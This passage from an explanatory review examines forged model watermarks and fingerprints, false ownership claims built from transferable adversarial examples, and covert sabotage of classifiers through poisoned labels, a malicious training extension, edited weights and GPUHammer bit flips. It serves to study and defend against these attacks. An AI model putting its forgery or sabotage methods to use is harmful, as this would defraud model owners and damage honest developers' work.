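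For a mark in the weights, the search is almost trivial. In the previous section's example, the averaged filters were w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), and a row of the key gave a 1 if its products with w added up to zero or more. Suppose Marlow wants to read the bits 0 and 1 from these weights. It draws a random row, (0.3, −0.6, 0.1), whose products with w add up to 0.16, which gives a 1. Marlow wants a 0, so it reverses every sign in the row, which changes the sum to −0.16. A second random row, (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), gives 0.24 and can stay as it is. Marlow could make a key this way that reads its name from any model, without training anything.

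Fan and colleagues forged their keys by optimisation. A 256-bit forgery took 50 seconds, or 2.5 per cent of the time needed to train the model, and the test still recovered every bit correctly after they had fine-tuned the model for another task. To forge a trigger set, they gave ordinary pictures random labels and adjusted faint noise on each picture until the model gave the assigned label. This took 100 seconds and required no training data. The model gave the assigned label to every trigger, genuine or forged. After fine-tuning for a task with 100 classes, it still did so for 25.0 per cent of the genuine triggers and 27.8 per cent of the forged ones.

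They also offer a proof that a forgery always exists if the model's accuracy on its ordinary task does not depend on the mark. The forger holds the weights fixed, which keeps the accuracy the same, and searches for the key or trigger set with the smallest test error. The proof does not show that this error will be small enough to pass. Reversing signs establishes this for marks in the weights, but the evidence for trigger sets is experimental.

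One remedy for false ownership claims makes a network's accuracy depend on its watermark. Passport layers in the network scale the output of each filter by a factor computed from the weights and a secret input, the passport. The signs of these factors encode the owner's signature. The network classifies badly with a wrong passport, so a claimant must present one that lets the network classify accurately.

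Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, forged working passports. Their attacker has all the weights but not the passport. The attacker replaces each passport layer with an ordinary scaling layer, adds a small network that adjusts the scale factors, and trains only these new parts, using a tenth of the training data. For a classifier with 18 passport layers, accuracy fell from 94.8 to 92.1 per cent, and 47 per cent of the signature's bits changed, about as many as would differ in an unrelated signature. The abstract gives the loss as below 2 per cent, but four of the ten classifiers of this type lost slightly more. On a harder dataset with 256 kinds of object, accuracy fell from 55.4 to 47.9 per cent. Passports therefore make forgery harder, since the forger needs suitable data and may lose accuracy,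 but they don't prevent it.

### What a dated record settles

An owner can show who came first by publishing a commitment, which is a short code computed from the model, the trigger set and the owner's name. The code reveals none of these, but the owner can later release the files so that anyone can check that they produce it. A trusted service or a public register records the date.

Suppose Fernhill registers a commitment on 1 March and releases its classifier on 1 April. Marlow can't add a mark to the classifier or derive one from it without having access to it, so any commitment by Marlow will carry a later date. This defeats both kinds of forgery if Fernhill registers before anyone else can access the weights. Few owners seem to have done so. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, knew of no existing model with a timestamp.

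An accused thief can also exploit a missing date. Suppose Fernhill publishes a marked dataset and accuses Marlow of training on it. *Forging the Unforgeable* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which Marlow learns of the mark only from the accusation. Marlow searches the dataset for marked images, which tend to contain unusual fine detail, and checks which label they trigger in its own model. It then trains a clean model on the remaining images, and trains a small generator to produce a pattern that looks different from Fernhill's but triggers the same label in both models. Marlow presents this pattern as its own mark.

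Li and colleagues tested six marking methods on two image datasets and two types of network. They identified the marked images with over 99 per cent accuracy for five methods and 90.2 per cent for the sixth. The forged patterns worked about as well as the genuine ones. In one test on ImageNet images, the owner's pattern produced the intended label 81.0 per cent of the time and the forgery 86.9 per cent.

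Li and colleagues also prove that no test of a model's behaviour can distinguish two patterns with identical effects, but this almost follows from the definition, and most of their evidence comes from the experiments. The forgery lets Marlow make a counterclaim, but it doesn't explain why Marlow's model responds to Fernhill's pattern. A judge could also ask Marlow for a dataset that contains the rival pattern. If Fernhill had registered its pattern before publishing the data, the dates would settle the dispute, but Li and colleagues say that owners seldom do this because of the cost and trouble.

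### Evidence that is older than its target

Comparing dates does not expose a false claim if the accuser registered the evidence before the suspect trained the model. Liu and colleagues tried to falsely claim an independently trained model with evidence that would pass every check a careful judge might make, including the date check.

In their procedure, an accuser claims that a suspect's model derives from his own, and a judge decides. The claim contains a trigger set, any further information the method needs, and a dated commitment to these, the accuser's model and his name. The judge makes four checks:

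1. The accuser's own model gives the expected labels for enough of the triggers.
2. The suspect's model does the same.
3. The accuser's files match his commitment.
4. His commitment is older than the suspect's, if the suspect has one.

A trigger counts as a match only if its expected label is wrong, because any competent classifier would output a correct label. The judge needs only black-box access to the suspect's model. Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 published methods, excluding those that place marks in the weights, and found that all fit this procedure once the dated commitment is added.

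The result depends on how many matches the judge requires. To set this threshold before any claim arrives, the judge trains a model, builds a trigger set for it, and makes copies of it as well as independent models. Liu and colleagues consider three thresholds. The independent threshold is the highest score of any independent model, which catches most thieves but endangers honest developers. The extracted threshold is the lowest score of any copy, which protects honest developers better but lets a thief escape by slightly disguising a copy. The mixed threshold averages the scores of both groups, and they consider it the most sensible in practice. For the trigger-set method of Adi and colleagues, described in the previous section, the three thresholds on CIFAR-10 were 10.0, 48.0 and 29.0 per cent.

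The attack uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. These inputs often cause errors in other models trained for the same task, a property called transferability. An honest owner using Adi and colleagues' method trains a model to memorise the trigger labels, but a dishonest one can skip this step. Marlow could take 100 ordinary leaf photographs and alter each until its own classifier misdiagnoses it. If Fernhill later trains its own classifier independently and it makes the same mistakes, the judge will see 100 unusual inputs on which the two models agree.

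Marlow can make this more likely by training several reference models and looking for alterations that fool all of them. In a simplified case, a classifier takes two pixels, multiplies each by a weight, and outputs "rust" if the sum is positive and "mildew" otherwise. Marlow may change each pixel by at most 1.

| Classifier | Weights | Original score | Lower both pixels | Lower the first, raise the second |
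|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow's | (3, 1) | 1.2 | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| Marlow's reference model | (2, −2) | 2.4 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| Fernhill's, trained later | (1.5, −0.5) | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

If Marlow uses only its own classifier, it lowers both pixels, and Fernhill's classifier still correctly outputs "rust". When Marlow adds the reference model's weights to its own classifier's, the sum is (5, −1), so it lowers the first pixel and raises the second. All three classifiers then output "mildew", including Fernhill's, which Marlow has never seen.

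Liu and colleagues did the same for whole pictures with the function

ℒ(x̂, y) = L(F(x̂), y) + (1/n) Σ L(Fᵢ(x̂), y),

where x̂ is the altered picture, F the accuser's model, F₁ to Fₙ his n reference models, and L the loss for label y. To obtain a particular wrong label, they set y to that label and minimised ℒ. If any wrong label would do, they set y to the correct one and maximised it. They took 100 small steps and let no pixel move more than 16 from its original value, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. People could still easily recognise the pictures.

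### What the attack achieved

In their hardest test on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues split the dataset into two parts with no pictures in common and trained the accuser's model on one part and the suspect's on the other. The two models also had different structures. The accuser's model was 89.3 per cent accurate and the suspect's 86.3 per cent. The researchers ran a similar test on ten classes from ImageNet. They also built a trigger set of celebrity faces and sent it to Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that identifies features of faces, without knowing the service's structure or training data. Each trigger set contained 100 pictures, and the scores are averages of five runs.

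They attacked five methods besides Adi and colleagues'. EWE ties a mark to features the model needs for its ordinary task. The blind watermark uses a second network to make triggers that look like ordinary pictures. DAWN gives customers a few wrong answers, so that a copy trained on those answers learns the errors. Lukas and colleagues' fingerprint uses adversarial examples that fool copies but not independent models. The fifth is dataset inference, from the previous section. Its row shows the rescaled difference between private and comparison pictures instead of a share of matches. The brackets give the mixed and extracted thresholds.

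| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ten classes | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 94.3 (29.0, 48.0) | 72.6 (23.5, 32.0) | 68.4 (42.4, 59.0) |
| EWE | 69.3 (32.9, 64.0) | 87.6 (37.5, 63.0) | 68.0 (2.9, 2.0) |
| Blind watermark | 94.3 (61.5, 100) | 72.6 (65.0, 100) | 68.4 (55.5, 56.0) |
| DAWN | 69.3 (38.5, 76.0) | 87.6 (42.5, 82.0) | 68.0 (26.0, 45.0) |
| Lukas and colleagues | 94.3 (57.5, 87.0) | 72.6 (30.0, 46.0) | 68.4 (28.5, 36.0) |
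| Dataset inference | 100 (81.4, 72.8) | 100 (69.6, 62.6) | 99.9 (14.1, 8.2) |

Every false claim passed the mixed threshold. According to the paper's text, the claims also passed the extracted threshold for every method except the blind watermark, but in the tables the score for DAWN on CIFAR-10 is 69.3 per cent, below the extracted threshold of 76.0 per cent. The DAWN claims did pass that threshold when the two models shared a structure or training data, with scores of 100 and 78.3 per cent.

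The results for the six methods are not independent confirmations. Three methods accept any wrong label, so the same kind of trigger set gave all three the same score. EWE and DAWN share a score because both require a particular label. Within each group, the methods' results differ only because their thresholds differ.

Some of the thresholds were also too weak to be good evidence of copying. On CIFAR-10, dataset inference gave an independent model a score of 90.0 and a copy a score of 72.8, so an accuser could make a false claim with little or no manipulation. For EWE on faces, independent models scored as high as 3.7 per cent and copies as low as 2.0 per cent, so no threshold could have separated them.

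Another weakness of the Rekognition test is that it had only two possible labels. A model guessing between them at random would match about half of the triggers and pass Adi and colleagues' mixed threshold of 42.4 per cent about 93 times in 100. The score of 68.4 per cent is much stronger evidence than merely passing the threshold, since random guessing would match 68 or more of 100 triggers only about once in 5,000 attempts. The test shows that the altered faces fooled a commercial service the researchers had not used to make them, but it did not involve a registered claim, a judge or a dispute with Amazon.

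The attack needed little computing time. Building a trigger set took between 9 and 19 minutes on one graphics processor. CIFAR-10 also required ten reference models at 18 minutes each, so the whole preparation took a little over three hours, plus the time to train the accuser's own model. An accuser can use the same trigger set against many suspects. The researchers started with two reference models and added more until the scores were high enough. If they measured those scores on the suspect's model, they had an advantage over a real accuser, who would have to test on his own models.

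An accuser can succeed with a less accurate model than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, an accuser's model with 75.0 per cent accuracy passed every mixed threshold against a suspect's model with 86.3 per cent accuracy. The accuser needs data of the same kind as the suspect's, although Liu and colleagues leave open whether the attack works without it. A competitor in the same trade is therefore better placed than an outsider to make a false claim.

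### Protecting an honest developer

A judge can detect a trigger set that would incriminate any model by training several independent classifiers and running the accuser's triggers on them. If these classifiers also look like copies, a match with the suspect's model is not evidence of copying. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser who brings many disputes could learn how the judge's classifiers behave and choose triggers that do not flag them, so the judge should limit the number of disputes or charge for them. The check also depends on dated commitments showing that the accuser created his evidence before seeing the suspect's model. Otherwise, he can fit triggers to that model alone, and the judge's classifiers will not match them.

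The judge could instead create the triggers. For a watermark like that of Adi and colleagues, the judge would choose the pictures and labels, and the owner would train the model on them. The judge would have to do this for every model an owner wished to protect, although few ever lead to a dispute. Fingerprints are more convenient because the owner can register just the model, and the judge can create the fingerprint if a dispute arises.

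For trigger sets, having the judge draw the labels at random may be enough to prevent false claims. The previous section's odds against a chance match assumed random labels, but a false accuser can adjust the pictures to fit the labels. If he has to submit the finished pictures before the judge draws the labels, he can't do this, and those odds apply again.

Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024) apply a related idea to datasets in *Data Taggants*. They criticise earlier marks for offering no guarantee against false positives. They subtly alter a dataset so that models trained on it give randomly chosen labels to a secret set of strange pictures, then calculate the probability that a model would match those labels by chance. The calculation protects an honest developer only if the dataset's owner really drew the labels at random, so a suspicious judge would want to draw them or see proof that someone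 other than the owner did.

Accusers could also supply a mathematical proof that they had followed the prescribed procedure. This fails for trigger sets because the proof begins only after the accuser has chosen the pictures, which he can alter beforehand. The proof for fingerprints would have to cover the training of the accuser's model, which Liu and colleagues believe would take an overwhelming amount of computation.

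Honest developers can try to make their models harder to fool through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the matches from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent, but accuracy fell from 86.3 to 83.1 per cent. A false claim could still succeed under Adi and colleagues' mixed threshold of 29.0, though 32.5 is below the thresholds for the blind watermark and the fingerprint. Training also takes 3 to 30 times as long. An accuser could respond with larger alterations, but the judge might notice them.

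If Fernhill is falsely accused, it might do better to show how it trained its classifier. In proof-of-learning, the owner saves intermediate versions of a model and the data used between them, and the judge repeats some of the training steps. Thieves can forge these records too. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) describes attackers who fabricate the data or manipulate the training algorithm, and cruder attackers who present an existing trained model as the starting point. Liu and colleagues cite work in which forging a valid record took less work than the original training. A complete record would still support Fernhill's account, especially if Fernhill registered the intermediate versions during training.

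### Fingerprints with a target

Many fingerprints compare two models' outputs without requiring a wrong answer. To attack these fingerprints, *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) alters pictures to make them unusually easy to classify, rather than to cause errors. If a photograph shows rust so clearly that every leaf-disease classifier gives rust a probability near 1, the classifiers' outputs will be almost identical, and a test that looks for similar outputs may mistake independent models for copies.

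The experiments covered three fingerprints and two datasets, one of dog breeds and one of flowers. The table gives the average distance from the accuser's model, where a smaller distance suggests copying.

| Fingerprint and dataset | Independent model before | Independent model after | Real copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff, dogs | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| ModelDiff, flowers | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
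| Zest, dogs | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| Zest, flowers | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.072 |
| SAC, dogs | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| SAC, flowers | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.081 |

Shao, Zhu and colleagues conclude that all three fingerprints are vulnerable. ModelDiff clearly is, because the independent models ended up closer to the accuser's model than real copies did. With Zest, the independent models moved much closer but remained further away than the average copy, so whether a false claim succeeds depends on the threshold. The attack barely changed SAC's results, and on dogs SAC could hardly distinguish independent models from copies even beforehand.

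Their own method, FIT-Print, requires the suspect's model to reproduce a target, such as a small logo, that the owner has registered. The logo has 16 × 16 = 256 squares, each either +1 or −1. In one version of the method, the owner pairs an original picture xᵢ with an altered one, xᵢ + rᵢ, for each square and calculates

vᵢ = cos(M(xᵢ + rᵢ), M(xᵢ)) − cos(π/8),

where M(x) is the model's list of output probabilities and the first cosine measures how similar the two lists are, with 1 meaning that they are proportional. Since cos(π/8) is about 0.924, the square reads +1 if the similarity is at least 0.924 and −1 otherwise. The owner adjusts the alterations until his model and some modified copies of it reproduce the logo.

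A suspect's model counts as a copy if at most 31.6 per cent of the squares are wrong, which allows 80 errors. If each square independently had a 50 per cent chance of being right, an unrelated model would meet this threshold less than once in a billion tests. In the experiments, FIT-Print recognised all 48 reused models, including fine-tuned, pruned and extracted ones, and flagged none in 144 comparisons with independent models. IPGuard, the decision-boundary fingerprint from the previous section, flagged 30.6 per cent of the same comparisons, a much worse result than its inventors reported.

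Most of those 144 comparisons were easier than a dispute between competitors such as Fernhill and Marlow, whose models would both classify leaves. The experiment used four original models, two for dogs and two for flowers, and the independent models for each were the reused versions of the other three. In two thirds of the comparisons, the independent model therefore descended from an original built for the other subject.

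Shao, Zhu and colleagues also simulated a dishonest owner who includes independent models when adjusting the alterations, so that those models might reproduce his logo too. Their error rates hardly changed and stayed above the threshold. The margin was narrower when the service returned only labels, and independent models then got an average of 36.9 per cent of squares wrong in the version described above. The abstract reports a "100% defense success rate", but the researchers acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the method resists false claims.

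The formula also allows a simpler attack than the one they simulated. Two identical pictures have a similarity of 1, so they give +1 on every model, and two pictures of plainly different things will give −1 on almost any competent classifier. A dishonest owner could therefore produce any logo from such pairs unless the registry limits how pictures may be altered. Even with only unaltered pictures, every model would match a logo with at least 176 squares of +1. The billion-to-one figure does not apply in these cases, because it assumes that each square has an even chance of matching. A registry would have to inspect the pictures and choose or check the logo, and Shao, Zhu and colleagues note that no suitable registry yet exists.

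### Language models

There is less evidence on false claims over language models than over image classifiers, and more of it consists of arguments about design. One family of fingerprinting methods searches for a string of text that makes a particular model give a preset answer. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* describes one such method, TRAP, which repurposes strings originally designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards. The protected model responds with the preset answer, while other models give random ones. *iSeal* points out that anyone else who can query the model could also find such a string.

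That would be an ambiguity attack, since the claimant works from an existing model, and a commitment registered before the model's release would expose it. An accuser who prepares evidence in advance needs prompts that future models will answer in the same way, and ordinary knowledge might supply some of them. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* warns that unrelated models can answer natural questions identically because they share public knowledge, so matching answers alone do not prove ownership. A judge could reject obvious questions but might not know which obscure ones many models answer alike. *SWAP*, mentioned in the first section, describes evidence prepared in this way against soft prompts.

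Much of the work on language-model fingerprints still assumes that the accuser is honest. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), for instance, considers an adversary who steals the weights, modifies the model and filters suspicious queries, but not an accuser who lies.

*iSeal* gives more of the work to third parties. A registration authority chooses a set of texts and draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits, which it uses to build an encoder, a network that scrambles text. The owner trains the language model to recover the chosen texts from their scrambled versions, and in a dispute the judge picks which ones to send. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so two owners are very unlikely to receive the same one.

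The paper treats this number as its main protection against false claims, but Liu and colleagues' attack did not involve guessing a key. It probably matters more that the accuser chooses neither the key nor the texts, and so has little opportunity to prepare queries that unrelated models will answer as he wishes. This is the same idea as the judge-made trigger set, and it has the same drawback, since the authority must take part before each model's release.

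*iSeal* warns that a dishonest accuser could also make a false claim to obtain a suspect's weights and steal the model. The accuser would have a credible reason to ask a court for access to the weights, because fingerprints read from them are more reliable than other kinds.

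## Experiments on covert sabotage

Unlike a false ownership claim, which has to be made openly, covert sabotage works only while the victim blames the damage on something else. Researchers have damaged their own models by tampering with the training software, the stored weights and the memory chips. Many of these attacks made the model useless, which any owner would soon notice. A few reduced performance so slightly that the damage could pass for mediocre engineering. The owner's chance of discovering this kind of damage depends mostly on whether a clean version of the model exists for comparison.

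### What the victim can measure

Suppose Fernhill expects its classifier to be 94.4 per cent accurate, and the finished model scores 94.1. To find out whether the two figures really differ, a statistician asks how often the luck of the test sample alone would produce a gap this large. By convention, the gap counts as significant if the answer is below 5 per cent. For two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂, each scored on its own random sample of n items, that requires

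|p₁ − p₂| ≥ 1.96 · √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

Here the gap is 0.003 and the terms in the inner brackets add up to 0.108, so n must be about 46,000. CIFAR-10, which many of these experiments use, has 10,000 test images. With samples of that size, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.3 percentage points or more about 36 per cent of the time.

Even with 46,000 items, Fernhill would miss a true gap of 0.3 points about half the time, because the measured gap would come out smaller than 0.3 and fall short of the threshold. To detect the loss four times out of five, it would need about 95,000 items for each model.

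Scoring both models on the same photographs reduces the number needed, because photographs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose that, out of 10,000 photographs, only the first model gets 132 right and only the second gets 102 right. The gap is still 30 photographs, or 0.3 points, but it is now just significant, since 30/√(132 + 102) = 1.96. If the models differed on 500 photographs instead of 234, the same gap would not be significant, and Fernhill would need about 21,000 photographs to detect it. Two networks trained separately usually differ on many photographs, so using the same photographs helps most when one model is a slightly altered copy of the other.

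These calculations assume that Fernhill has both models. If someone interferes with training, Fernhill has no clean model, only a score of 94.1 per cent. It would have to train another classifier for comparison on a system it trusts, but even training runs without interference give slightly different results. If someone alters the model after training, Fernhill can compare it with the original file or with the original's recorded answers. It then does not need a significance test, because a single changed answer may be enough to show that something is wrong.

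### Mislabelled training data

A contributor to Fernhill's photograph collection can add wrong labels without access to its computers, but a few wrong labels scattered at random do little harm. If 1 per cent of the rust photographs are labelled "mildew", a network trained on them learns to give rust a probability of about 0.99, so it still answers "rust". To change the answer, Marlow would have to mislabel more than half of the rust photographs. Real networks can also memorise individual errors, so their accuracy may start to fall before that point.

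There is only weak evidence that outsiders can lower a large model's general accuracy by poisoning its training data. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) says that such poisoning has limited effectiveness on large-scale deep learning, and that real attackers usually control less than 0.1 per cent of an open data source. In Fernhill's collection of 300,000 photographs, that would be fewer than 300.

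Marlow could do more with the same number of photographs by concentrating them on one kind of case. Suppose Fernhill has only 200 pictures of early rust on young leaves. If Marlow contributes 290 similar pictures labelled "mildew", most pictures of that kind will be mislabelled. The classifier may then misdiagnose early rust while its overall accuracy hardly changes. Checking a random sample of labels is a poor defence, because a pathologist who rechecks 500 of the 300,000 labels has only about a 38 per cent chance of seeing any of Marlow's pictures.

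Rahaman and colleagues tested the effect of such concentrated errors, but gave the attacker much more access than a contributor has. They sorted images into 40 groups by appearance, chose one group, and changed its labels in the computer's memory during the last two passes through the training data. The models then gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer for 95 to 100 per cent of test images in that group, while accuracy on the other images barely changed. The files on disk kept their correct labels, so an audit of the dataset would have found nothing.

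The paper infers that such a model would pass ordinary validation, but whether it would depends on the size of the group. If the 40 groups were equal in size, each would contain 2.5 per cent of the test images, and misclassifying nearly all of one group would lower overall accuracy by about two percentage points. An owner who knew what accuracy to expect could detect that drop with 10,000 test images, and one who scored each disease separately would find the problem more easily.

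### Noise in the last stage of training

The same paper describes how a malicious extension to a runtime, the software that carries out a network's calculations, could make a whole model slightly worse. Developers install extensions from public repositories to speed up training or to support a particular chip, and some of these extensions can read and change the numbers that pass through the runtime. Signing a package does not prevent this, because a signature confirms that the package came from its publisher but not that the code is harmless.

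During training, the computer calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then uses the gradient to update the weights. The attack adds random noise between these two steps, once training is nearly finished. The attacker must be able to change the training software, but doesn't need the dataset, the test set or any knowledge of the network's structure. An employee with access to the training code also has this ability, as the ByteDance case in a later section illustrates.

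The attack measures how close the model is to its final state by comparing the gradient's current size with its peak. When this ratio falls below a set threshold, the attack adds noise with a standard deviation of

σ = α · (1 − current size / peak size) · s,

where s is the spread of the gradient's own values and α sets the strength. At this stage the training algorithm is making only small changes to the weights. The noise doesn't destroy what the model has learned, but it stops the weights from settling at their best values. An engineer sees a normal training curve that levels off a little too low.

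Rahaman and colleagues tested this on three standard image classifiers and three datasets. The table gives accuracies averaged over three runs. The last column, calculated from the formula at the start of this section, shows how many test images each model would need for the reported drop to be significant at the 5 per cent level on separate samples.

| Dataset and model | Clean | Sabotaged | Reported drop (points) | Test images needed per model |
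|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 94.6% | 0.1 | 390,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.4% | 94.1% | 0.3 | 46,000 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.8% | 89.2% | 2.5 | 1,100 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.8% | 76.0% | 1.8 | 4,200 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 75.8% | 2.3 | 2,600 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 70.8% | 68.0% | 2.9 | 1,900 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 64.9% | 0.8 | 27,000 |
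| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 69.6% | 69.1% | 0.5 | 65,000 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 67.2% | 65.7% | 1.5 | 7,600 |

The average drop was 1.4 points. With 10,000 test images per model, an owner who had a clean model for comparison could detect five of the nine drops.

The paper argues that the damage falls within the natural variation between training runs. Its results support this for only two of the nine models, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For the other seven, the drop is at least three times the standard deviation between clean runs, although three runs give only a rough estimate of that variation. An owner who repeated the training on a trusted machine would therefore have a good chance of discovering most of these losses. Someone who trained only once would have no second result for comparison, and suspicion alone may not justify repeating a run that costs millions of dollars.

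The noise is also easier to notice than the paper's description suggests. The paper describes it as two to three orders of magnitude below typical gradients early in training, but gradients are much smaller by the time the attack begins. In the experiments, α was 50 or 100. With α at 50 and the gradient at 40 per cent of its peak, the noise is 30 times the gradient's own spread. An engineer who recorded the gradients just before each update would probably see the jump. Five commercial or public malware scanners did not flag the malicious extension, but the researchers attribute this to a lack of rules covering such software, which the scanners' makers could add.

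The timing of the attack also varied. According to the text, the attack on the CIFAR models always began after the last scheduled reduction in the size of the training steps. In the results table, however, the attack on VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 began at epoch 73 of 120 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), well before the last reduction at epoch 102. The early start may have contributed to that model's drop, which was one of the largest.

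Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the sabotage a competitor would want. But a drop of 1.4 points means only 14 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 leaves, and a farmer is no more able to notice them than Fernhill is. Such a loss would matter most where buyers compare products by their scores on a public test, because a few tenths of a point can decide the ranking. To drive customers away through bad experiences, Marlow would do better to make the model misdiagnose one disease that matters to a particular group of growers.

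### Changing the stored weights

Someone who can write to Fernhill's finished model can sabotage it without waiting for training. In *Fault Sneaking Attack*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked for weight changes that would make a network misclassify a few chosen images without affecting its other answers. They assumed that the attacker knows the network's structure, all its weights and where each weight sits in memory, and can set any weight to any value, but does not have the owner's training or test data.

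The method chooses a list of changes δ that minimises

D(δ) + G(θ + δ),

where θ is the original list of weights. D measures the changes, either by counting the altered weights or by their overall size. G adds a penalty for each chosen image that does not yet get the wrong label and for each other image that no longer gets the right one. Suppose a leaf scores 6 for blight and 2 for rust, and the attacker wants the answer to be rust. The penalty is 6 − 2 = 4, and it falls to zero once rust has the highest score. The attacker can give some images more weight in G than others.

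Zhao and colleagues applied this to two small networks, one for MNIST handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. They changed only the last layer, which had 2,010 parameters. The table shows how the side effects depended on the number of images the attacker used, including both the chosen images and those whose answers the attacker wanted to keep the same.

| Images to misclassify | Images used in total | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
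|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 99.5% | 79.5% |
| 1 | 50 | 85.2% | 57.7% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 16 | 50 | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| 16 | 1,000 | 96.9% | 76.4% |

With only 50 images to guide it, the attack severely reduced the model's accuracy. With 1,000, accuracy fell by as little as one percentage point, because the attacker had many more examples of what to leave unchanged. In either case, the attack almost always succeeded when it targeted fewer than ten images, but when it targeted more, only about ten took the wrong label. To hide a single fault in one test with ten images in total, the attack altered 1,026 of the layer's 2,010 parameters.

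A competitor would gain little from ten wrong answers on pictures that customers will never send. The accompanying loss of general accuracy could be more useful, because the attacker can adjust it. On MNIST, an attack with 8 chosen images and 200 in total left the model 93.2 per cent accurate, and one with 500 in total left it 96.9 per cent accurate. An attacker who wanted a moderate general loss could aim for it directly, without the chosen images.

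However, even the smallest drop in accuracy in the table would be hard to hide from an owner who kept the original model. A fall from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent means that the model classifies at least 80 of MNIST's 10,000 test images differently. The owner would detect the change by rerunning the old test, or by comparing the weight file's hash with the original's, which requires no test images.

### Flipping bits in memory

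A running model's weights are stored in memory as binary digits, or bits. If one of these bits changes, the copy on disk remains intact, so checking the file won't reveal the change. The effect depends heavily on which bit changes. In the common 16-bit format, one bit gives a number's sign, five give its exponent (roughly, its order of magnitude), and ten give its digits. If a weight is 0.5, changing its lowest digit bit from 0 to 1 makes it 0.5005, while changing its highest exponent bit makes it 32,768. A weight that large can overwhelm everything else the network calculates.

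Research on this threat began with simulated faults. *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* (Ghavami, Movi and colleagues, 2021) describes how Liu and colleagues first explored such faults and how Rakin and colleagues (2019) found a way to identify the bits whose change does the most damage. These attacks usually aimed to reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing. In *DeepHammer* (2020), Yao, Rakin and Fan attacked models in real memory chips using Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that neighbouring rows lose charge and some of their bits flip. The attacker must know the model's weights to choose which bits to flip, and must get the chosen weights into memory cells that Rowhammer can flip.

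In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card, the kind of processor on which most models run. They found eight bits that could be flipped on an Nvidia A6000 and used four of them against five image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each attack, they moved the model in memory 50 times so that the weak bit fell on a different weight each time, and reported the worst result.

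| Bit that flipped | Effect on a weight of 0.5 | Average accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit (first memory location) | 32,768 | 71.26% → 0.08% |
| Highest exponent bit (second memory location) | 32,768 | 71.26% → 0.09% |
| Lowest digit bit | 0.5005 | 71.26% → 71.24% |
| A middle digit bit | 0.531 | 71.26% → 71.24% |

The models either collapsed completely or were almost unaffected. After two attempts, one of the exponent flips had reduced the five models' accuracy by an average of 20 per cent, which is consistent with one model collapsing and the other four being untouched. After eight attempts the average loss was over 99 per cent. The Hacker News (2026) and the paper's abstract both give GPUHammer's effect as "up to 80%". This is the loss in percentage points for the most accurate of the five models, which lost nearly all of its accuracy.

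To do this to Fernhill, Marlow would need to run programs on the same graphics card at the same time, which some cloud services allow by giving customers turns on a shared card. The attack also worked only because the memory manager immediately reused freed space and the owner had switched off the card's error correction. The researchers found no flips on two other Nvidia cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080. None of the eight flips on the A6000 could do similar damage to weights stored in the more precise 32-bit format.

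Error correction stores extra bits with the data so that the memory controller can repair one wrong bit and detect two. According to Lin and colleagues, it would have stopped GPUHammer, but it would have used about 6.5 per cent of the card's memory and slowed machine-learning tasks by 3 to 10 per cent. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that error correction is not a complete defence. Its attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same protected block of memory. Tests without error correction found 387 blocks with two wrong bits, which the controller would detect but could not repair, and two blocks with three wrong bits, which it could miss or "repair" incorrectly.

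With error correction switched on, the attack caused about one unrepairable error an hour on an A6000. Each error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it, so an attacker could interrupt a service this way but not degrade it unnoticed. Lin and colleagues also used the errors to take full control of the host computer. Three slightly earlier attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, had done so on cards without error correction. The GPUThor experiments did not include sabotage of a model, but an intruder with full control could alter weights as precisely as Zhao and colleagues assumed. GPUThor did not work on the newer generations of cards that the team tested, or on cards with other types of memory.

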